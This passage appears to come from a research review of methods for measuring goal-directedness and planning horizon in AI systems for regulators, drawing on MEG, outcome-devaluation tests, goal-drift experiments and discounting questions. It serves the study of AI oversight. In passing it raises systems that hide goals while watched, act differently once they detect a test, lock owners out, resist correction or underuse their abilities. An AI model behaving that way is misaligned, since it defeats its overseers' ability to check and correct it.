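The proof that the algorithm labels everything correctly relies on five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation. The experimenter must also be able to change every relevant feature of the world in a way the system can learn about. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, that could mean retraining it in each altered world, which an outside inspector could hardly do without the developer's help.

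Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether its training process is included. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning stay fixed after training, so they would keep doing the same thing if their actions began to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent by itself, but is one together with its training process. They draw the same distinction between a thermostat alone and a thermostat together with its design process. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. A regulator using this definition would have to either exempt many trained networks or count thermostats as agents. A language model is harder to classify because, without retraining, it can respond to a message saying that prices have changed.

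### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' method detects whether an agent is present but doesn't measure the degree of agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a continuous measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

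The analyst first writes the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system might pursue the goal well or badly, so the analyst needs a prediction for every level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The most random policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The analyst then picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the system really does. In slightly simplified notation,

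$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\hat\pi(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum runs over the predicting policies π̂ for utility function *U*. At step *t* the system observes *s_t*, has *n_t* options and makes decision *d_t*. The first logarithm increases with the probability the prediction gave to the actual decision, and the second is the score of a purely random guess.

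### The calculation for one choice

Suppose the shop buys sunscreen from one of two suppliers each morning. It sees both prices, and the goal under test is to buy from the cheaper one. Let the utility be +1 for the cheaper supplier and −1 for the dearer one. The predicting policies then choose the cheaper supplier with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows, *p* approaches 1.

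If the system picks the cheaper supplier 80% of the time, the best prediction also has *p* = 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits, the score is

$$0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2-\log_2 0.5\approx-0.72+1=0.28$$

A prediction of 90% would have earned only 0.21 bits, because it does badly on the mornings when the system buys from the dearer supplier. If the system always picks the cheaper supplier, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. If the system tosses a coin, no prediction beats a random guess, and the score is 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for a similar example with a mouse, which gives 0.69 where the answer here is 1 bit, and 0.19 where it is 0.28.)

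A system that always picks the more expensive supplier also scores 1 bit, because the rationality parameter can be negative. The predicting policy then favours the worse option and predicts this system perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the measure reflects how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal is an accident, and that reliable failure is also unlikely to be an accident. They offer a variant that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, for those who would prefer to call such a system negatively goal-directed.

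| How often the system picks the cheaper supplier | MEG in bits | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

The unsigned version is somewhat useful in an inspection. A shop system that always overpays isn't pursuing low costs, but it may well be pursuing another goal, such as the supplier's profit.

The scores also add up over decisions. Over 365 mornings of unrelated choices, a system that is right 80% of the time scores about 101 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits for a system that is right every time for 100 mornings. A choice between 1,024 suppliers, with one uniquely best, could yield 10 bits in one morning. A legal threshold in bits would therefore have to specify the number of decisions and how finely the inspector divides the options.

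### Many steps and unknown goals

Most decisions affect later ones. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for *Markov decision processes*, which are problems made up of steps in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. The predicting policy has the same form as before, but each option's immediate utility gives way to a value *Q* that also counts what follows:

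$$\hat\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_t(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_t(s,d')}},\qquad Q_t(s,d)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',d')}\right]$$

The last term is a softened maximum over the values of the options in the next situation, *s′*. When β is large, this term is close to the value of the best option.

The algorithm starts with a guess for β and computes *Q* backwards from the final step. It then raises β if the actual policy achieves more utility than the predicting policy, and lowers β if it achieves less. Repeating these steps leads to the best β because there is only one maximum. For a perfectly optimal policy, however, β goes to infinity and the score only approaches its final value.

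An inspector often won't know which goal to test. In that case the algorithm also searches over utility functions, for instance by representing one as a neural network and adjusting its weights along with β. The search may miss the goal that predicts best, so the result is only a lower bound. The inspector must still specify what the goal could be about. If it could be about the system's own actions, every policy without randomness could get the maximum score. For example, a shop system that followed a fixed calendar would appear perfectly directed at doing so. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

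The algorithm was tested on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without falling off the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. One experiment varied how often policies chose actions at random.

| Share of random choices | Score for the environment's actual reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
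| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fell towards zero as the policies became more random, as they should. In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal but the target grew from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. An easier goal generally gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies achieve it by luck. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares.

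These figures also show problems with the measure. For the one-square target, the search over goals averaged only 34.3, while using the actual reward gave 37.8, so the search missed a better answer that the researchers already knew. An optimal policy scored 37.8, but one with 10% random choices scored 2.4, a very large drop for occasional mistakes. This is probably because the predicting policies rarely make costly mistakes, whereas the tested policies were as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, so the two methods could disagree about the same error-prone agent.

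### Comparing ways of producing a policy

MacDermott and colleagues expect that their computation may become intractable for large problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for something cheaper. They imagine producing policies by different methods, and score a policy by how much more likely it is to come from a goal-directed method. One method picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The score is

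$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

If both methods are equally common, a classifier trained to tell which method produced a policy gives the score directly. If it assigns a policy a 75% probability of coming from optimisation, then *G* is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

A third method gives reward in only a few places. To do well with such sparse rewards, a policy generally has to act for a reward many steps away, so Xu and Rivera expect these policies to be far-sighted. Comparing them with policies for ordinary random rewards would make *G* a rough indicator of far-sightedness as well.

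They generated 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions, then solved half of them to get optimised policies and gave the other half random policies. In every state, one action left the agent where it was. How often a policy used that action was the best single predictor of whether it was optimised. Optimised policies stayed put less often and moved to states from which they could reach more other states. This fits the claim in earlier theoretical work on power-seeking that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. A neural network classified the policies no better than a simple logistic regression.

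Xu and Rivera ran an analogous test on language models. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every word fragment of the text, others from a single random fragment or from ten. A classifier trained to distinguish these copies by their activations also correctly ranked copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It rated the training signal as sparsest in the single-fragment copies, followed by the ten-fragment copies and then those trained on every fragment.

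The experiment shows that the density of the training signal can be detected in the network. This is weak evidence about goals, because there is no obvious reason why a model that learned to predict one word fragment per problem would give more weight to distant consequences than a model that learned to predict every fragment. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness for checking the classifier.

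### What the score leaves out

None of these scores measures capability. A single line of code that compares two prices gets the full 1 bit for choosing a supplier, and a superintelligent system couldn't get more. A system can also score low on a goal it has because it lacks the ability to pursue it. For example, a shop system that aimed for profit but couldn't forecast the weather might buy sunscreen almost at random and score close to zero for profit. Evaluators could correct for this by first measuring what a system can do and then how much of that ability it uses. Researchers have tried this with language models.

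The scores also give little information about planning horizon. *Agency in Humans and AI* lists goal-directedness and planning as separate dimensions of agency, and recommends describing an agent by its profile over seven dimensions because a single scale can't capture the differences. A sponge larva, for example, can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but cannot plan.

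MEG has no discount factor and adds up utility over however many steps the analyst chooses. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. In their example, any agent that pursues a goal for next week must also appear to pursue one for tomorrow. They count this as an advantage, because an inspector needn't watch for years to find evidence of a goal.

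This is also a limitation when the aim is to recognise long-term planning agents. Suppose the orders that the shop system places in March affect June's profit only through the stock it holds at the end of March. If the system scores highly for June's profit, it must score at least as highly for the stock. But a high score for the stock doesn't show whether the system is aiming for June's profit or only for full shelves. The inspector can find the goal-directed behaviour quickly, but still has to determine how far ahead the goal lies.

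MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A high score can also reflect a goal that merely coincides with the real one during the test, as with the agent that appeared to be seeking a coin when it was running to the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining MEG with the interventions of Kenton and colleagues to see which goal still predicts the behaviour after conditions change, but leave this to future work. If the system can recognise a test, even the combined method might only show how it behaves when it detects one.

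### Whether the quantity is objective

Better measures might fill these gaps. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are technical. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, searching and wandering lead to the same result, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. MEG is also zero if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases aren't very damaging to MEG. A score of zero means the test provided no evidence, and an experimenter who wants evidence can put cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think problems of this sort could easily be addressed.

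Their point about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it might want to eat it now or save it for later. It might also want to keep the cheese from somebody else. We can always add a condition to a goal, and if the condition never makes a difference in the test, the test can't distinguish the goal with the condition from the goal without it. For the shop system, "maximise profit" and "maximise profit while the owner can check the accounts" predict the same behaviour for as long as the owner can check the accounts. The difference matters to the owner because the system might behave differently once the owner can no longer check them.

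They also argue that the mathematics behind MEG fits a world where only one agent is pursuing goals. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. The same is true of a shop with a competitor across the road. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

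They think looking inside the system doesn't make the measurement objective, because different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a fair reason to doubt that a goal can be read from a network's weights, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, whose classifier read activations, the values a network computes as it runs.

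Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument. They break agency into four properties. An agent has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to what it observes. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

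An evaluator could draw the boundary of the shop system around the language model alone, or also include the scaffold that stores its notes or the developer who retrains it every month. The evaluator also needs a principle for excluding trivial goals, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. Whether a policy that always responds in the same way to the same input is adaptive depends on whether any change of output counts as adaptation or only a change in the policy itself. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

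Formal measures of goal-directedness depend partly on how the analyst models the system. Kenton and colleagues state that the results of their method for identifying agents depend on which variables the model includes. They analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good those actions are. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one, and they accept both as accurate. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method can find an agent in one diagram of a situation and none in another diagram of essentially the same causal model. Their own measure avoids that problem, but it still depends on the variables and goals that the analyst selects. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative in the title of their paper.

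A measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. A car's speed is also relative, and speed limits work because everybody measures it relative to the road. Similarly, a regulator could publish a standard simulated shop, with a fixed list of decisions, outcomes, candidate goals and rules for calculating the score. Two inspectors who tested the same system would then get nearly the same result. MEG involves no chance when the goal is known and the policy is fully known. When the algorithm searches for the goal, repeated runs differ by about 8% in the most variable of the CliffWorld tests with optimal policies, and averaging many runs would reduce this variation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

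This reply meets one requirement of an operational definition, that two inspectors get the same answer, but it doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing. The road is a good frame for speed limits because speed relative to the road predicts how much damage a crash will do. Abel and colleagues suggest that people could choose frames for agency by how well the frames predict or explain, and a regulator needs to predict whether a system would resist control. Nobody has shown that a MEG score in a simulated shop predicts whether a system would lock out its owner. The closest result in these papers is Xu and Rivera's finding that optimised policies keep more options open, which comes from environments with 10 states.

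A threshold on such a score would be a poor way to decide which systems to ban. A low threshold would cover even the line of code that compares two prices, while a high one would miss systems whose real goals the inspector hadn't thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The measures are better suited to comparing versions of one system in one fixed environment. If a new version of the shop system scored much higher for "the owner cannot change the password" than the last, a regulator would have good reason to investigate, whether or not the score was objective in the philosophers' sense.

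## What can tests of behaviour show about a system's goals and how far ahead they reach?

Computing a score for goal-directedness requires a list of candidate goals and a full description of the system's choices. An easier approach is to change one thing that should matter to a system with a particular goal, and see whether its behaviour changes. Animal psychologists use a well-established version of this, called *outcome devaluation*, to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit.

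### Making the outcome worthless

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure for testing whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, without the lever, the experimenter gives it pellets and an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Then the rat gets the lever back. If it was pressing because it expected a pellet and wanted one, it now presses less. If it had learned to press whenever it was in the box, it keeps pressing, even though it would refuse the pellet. Psychologists call the behaviour a *goal-directed action* if it depends on the current value of the outcome, and a *habit* if it doesn't.

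The lever produces nothing during the final test, because otherwise the rat could discover that pressing now leads to something nasty, and even a habit would fade. A control group receives the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so sickness alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Experimenters can also devalue an outcome more gently. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, they gave mice 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavoured drink the mice had been working for or a different flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

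An inspector cannot tell from the amount of training alone whether an action is goal-directed or a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In one experiment that Bouton reports, rats pressed a lever during a 30-second tone and were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other procedures produce habits after about 360. The predictability of the reward made the difference, since rats formed a habit when they earned a pellet in every tone but not when they earned one in only half the tones.

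The test can also give a false result. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter fails to devalue the outcome properly. For example, a rat may keep pressing because it still likes the pellets, rather than out of habit.

### The same test for an AI system

Suppose the shop's owner tells the system in March that the government will ban sunscreen sales from June. A system that buys sunscreen to sell it in June should cancel its order, while one that follows a fixed calendar will buy the usual 200 bottles. The owner could announce a ban on umbrellas instead on another run, to check that the system isn't just reacting to bad news. The inspector should look only at orders placed before the ban affects sales, for the same reason that the rat's lever produces nothing.

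This design can also test how far ahead the system plans. The inspector could offer the system goods that will sell only in one month, announce that there will be no demand that month, and repeat this for months further and further away. The most distant month for which the announcement changes the system's March orders gives a lower bound on its horizon, because the system may take later months into account but have no useful way to act on them yet.

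If the system keeps buying, it may be following a routine, but it may also have misunderstood the ban or want full shelves for their own sake. The inspector could rule out a misunderstanding by asking it, in a separate session, what the sunscreen will be worth in June, much like offering the rat a pellet to see whether it refuses. If the system stops buying, that is stronger evidence, though it could still be imitating shopkeepers who cancelled orders after similar announcements.

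The test also works only if the system can take in the news. A language model can read an announcement, but a network that receives only prices and stock counts can't, so testing it would have the same retraining problem as Kenton and colleagues' method.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to outcome devaluation. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate a square grid towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids measured between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares and ranged from completely open to mazes. The researchers generated 10 random grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

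The model made the optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. In open grids every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 67% were. Mazes are harder than open grids, so the lower figure does not show that the model was less goal-directed in them.

Arghal and colleagues checked for memorised routines by reflecting, rotating and transposing the grids, and by swapping the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same but would disrupt a rule such as "go right, then down". None of them made a statistically significant difference. A model that had learned only particular layouts would probably have done worse on the altered grids.

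Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid with no key (71% against 76%).

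Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, fetching the useless key resembles a habit, though one learned from text rather than from practice in these grids. An inspector who saw only the grids with locked doors would have concluded that the model was planning sensibly.

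The researchers also used probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The reconstructed maps were about 70% accurate and usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map, and that its moves were still aimed at the goal.

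That is useful because behaviour alone can't distinguish a confused agent from an indifferent one. But the evidence isn't conclusive. Often two of the four moves lead towards the goal, so even a badly wrong map would match some mistakes by luck. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. When the researchers altered the activations to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

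Another probe tried to read the next ten moves from the activations before the model started reasoning. It got all of the first five right in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because moves in a grid often repeat, but the result is some sign that the model represents more than its next move.

### Inability or lack of effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate inability from lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

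$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where *R* stands for average performance. The three values are what the system achieves, what it would achieve by acting at random, and what it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In an invented example, buying at random earns a shop £200 a week, and one system earns £500. Separate tests of its forecasting and pricing suggest that it could earn £800, so its score is 300/600, or 0.5. Another system earns only £350, but this is all that its poor forecasting allows, so its score is 1. The less profitable system is the more goal-directed one.

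To estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure every block several times. The researchers also asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated an agent that made the same errors as the model did on that simpler task, but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. They used the simulated agent's result as their estimate of the best the model could do on the full task.

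In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while the test replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions. The last task combined all of these elements. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

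Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Two of OpenAI's models built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Both scored very high on the task with random actions and distractions, although no model solved that task perfectly, which is the kind of case the definition is designed for.

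The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is decent evidence that the score measures a stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said the answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it remained well below its ceiling.

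The method relies on the model trying hard on the subtasks. If it makes little effort there too, the researchers will underestimate what it can do and overestimate its goal-directedness. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise a failure of planning looks like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

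For a regulator, the main limitation is that the experiment measures effort towards a goal supplied in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage a tenth measurement. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing another goal rather than lacking one. The score is also weak evidence about planning horizon, because the tallest tower is only a few steps away.

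### Keeping a goal over a long run

An agent with a long-term goal must keep pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language models do this in a simulated investment firm. The prompt gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over the following simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to change its goal. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal, compared with the share it invested without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

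The drift scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the model's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely. So in these simple runs, the drift score partly measured how clear the instructions were.

In a more demanding version, the model had to pursue profit, notice when the firm had reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). All the models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

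Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length produced much less drift in nearly every case, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's past answers with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense answers. They conclude that models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour already in the conversation, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

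This also matters for interpreting good results. A model that buys low-emission shares for 30 quarters may be pursuing low emissions, or it may be copying what it did in the first quarter. The switch distinguishes the two much as devaluation does, because a copying model will continue the old behaviour even though it no longer serves the goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, with minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the models took over after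 a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others correctly identified the goal and bought suitable shares with new money, but failed to sell the old ones.

The researchers also rewrote the goal in the prompt halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one. An inspector who measured only persistence would give a high mark to the models that kept the old goal. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder for people to correct.

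Neither experiment shows that a model has a long planning horizon, because a model that minimised only the current quarter's emissions could get a perfect score. Arike and colleagues also advise against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model of the time.

### A short-sighted learner that acts for the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a direct test of planning horizon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They gave a learner with a discount factor of zero the chance to give up some immediate reward for a larger reward later. At each step, the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice at the previous step.

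| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by one point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An ideal agent would cooperate only if its discount factor were above 0.5, so a learner with a factor of zero should always defect.

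With an ordinary training method, the learners almost always ended up defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although their rewards and discount factor were unchanged.

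The outer loop compares learners by their results, which favours those that cooperated earlier. This happened even when the loop compared learners after every step and so never added up rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given time. Q-learning, another learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop, because its own past behaviour made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

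Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem, because the benefits of each learner's cooperation then went to the next one. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced recommenders that predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests faster and further.

So a regulator can't treat the discount factor in a developer's code as the system's objective horizon. For example, a developer might train many copies of the shop's system to maximise each day's takings, then keep those with the best record over the year.

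But the experiment doesn't show that the learners planned. Each cooperating learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it had no way to predict the next step. Its behaviour served a later reward because the outer loop had selected for that. It therefore wouldn't meet the 2024 definition, which requires a long-term planning agent to *expect* its plan to serve the goal. A simple behavioural test can't distinguish a system that has this expectation from one that was only selected to act as if it did.

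### Blocking a later step

If a system does something now only to make a later step possible, it should stop once the later step is unavailable. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a *strategic link score*:

$$\text{link}=P(\text{early action})-P(\text{early action}\mid\text{later action blocked})$$

Suppose the shop system has a 90% chance of ordering sunscreen in March, and this falls to 20% when the owner announces that the system won't be able to advertise in May. The link between the order and the advertising is the difference, 0.7. If the chance stayed at 90%, the link would be zero, and the system would have had some other reason to buy.

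Two agents can behave identically and still have different link scores. In one of the paper's examples, two agents with different rewards make the same two choices in a row. The first agent gives up half a point at the first choice to reach a reward of 2.5 at the second. For the other agent, the first choice is better by itself. Blocking the second choice changes only the first agent's behaviour, so its link is 1 and the other agent's is 0. Many combinations of goal and horizon fit one record of behaviour, and this test helps with that problem because the inspector also sees what the agent would have done otherwise.

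Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used the score to estimate how far ahead drivers plan in a traffic simulator. Drivers could stay on a direct road with ten junctions or leave it at any junction for a faster but longer motorway. When the researchers closed the direct road after the tenth junction, a far-sighted driver should have joined the motorway at the first junction, to use the higher speed limit for as long as possible. But the largest change before the closure was at the ninth junction, where the share of drivers staying on the direct road fell by 25 percentage points. By this measure, drivers as a group planned only about one junction ahead.

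The closure also changed choices at the first junction, but in the unexpected direction, with more drivers taking the direct road than before. Some had previously avoided it because of congestion, which the closure reduced. The link score therefore measures how the whole system reacts, and an inspector still has to work out why. For instance, drivers who find out about a closure late will look short-sighted even if they plan well.

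An inspector of an AI system would face the same difficulty, since the system must learn about the blocked step early enough to change its plans. A missing link may also mean that the system had an alternative. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez note that if an action prepares for either of two later steps, blocking only one may have no effect. For example, the shop system might still buy sunscreen in March if it could sell the stock to hotels instead of advertising it. This test still seems the most promising behavioural test of horizon, because it needs no access to the network and no assumption about the system's discount factor.

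### Asking for a choice between sooner and later

The most direct way to measure patience is to offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), this method is standard in behavioural economics because it separates patience from effort, attention and planning. It takes little computation with language models, since each choice takes only one word.

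*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) uses eight questions of this kind. Each offers the model a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an early payment in one week, which falls from 20 cents to 13 cents in one-cent steps. Suppose a model takes 17 cents after one week but would wait for the 20 cents if the early payment were only 16. If it values money in proportion to the amount and discounts at a constant rate, a three-week delay reduces a payment to between 80% and 85% of its value. That gives a weekly discount factor of about 0.93 to 0.95, or an effective horizon of 14 to 19 weeks. A model that waits even when it could have 19 cents early has an effective horizon of more than 58 weeks, but the questions can't set an upper limit on it.

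The calculation only makes sense if a model chooses the later payment more often as the extra money increases, and less often as the delay increases. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not do this, including several that reason before answering. A discount factor fitted to these models' answers would not mean much.

The answers also depend on the language of the question. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people, and that GPT-3.5 put getting the reward sooner ahead of everything else. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense less strongly than English does. Both models are old, so these results may no longer hold, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept that switching a system to German makes it a long-term planner. Goli and Singh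 also warn that asking models directly about their preferences can give misleading results.

Better experiments vary the wording on purpose. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses 768 combinations of amounts and delays, which include the same ratio of later to sooner money at eight scales. A model that answered differently for $10 against $20 than for $1,000 against $2,000 would be reacting to more than the ratio. The experiment gives most delays in days so that a change of unit, such as from "weeks" to "months", doesn't also affect the answers.

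In that experiment, a user has received an offer and wants advice. A model that recommends waiting may be patient itself, or it may be repeating what financial advisers usually recommend. The model also gets nothing from either payment. Its answers are reasonable evidence about the advice it would give, but weak evidence about what it would do if it ran the shop. To find that out, the inspector has to let it run a shop and see whether it accepts losses in March for gains in June.

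### What a clean record is worth if the system recognises the test

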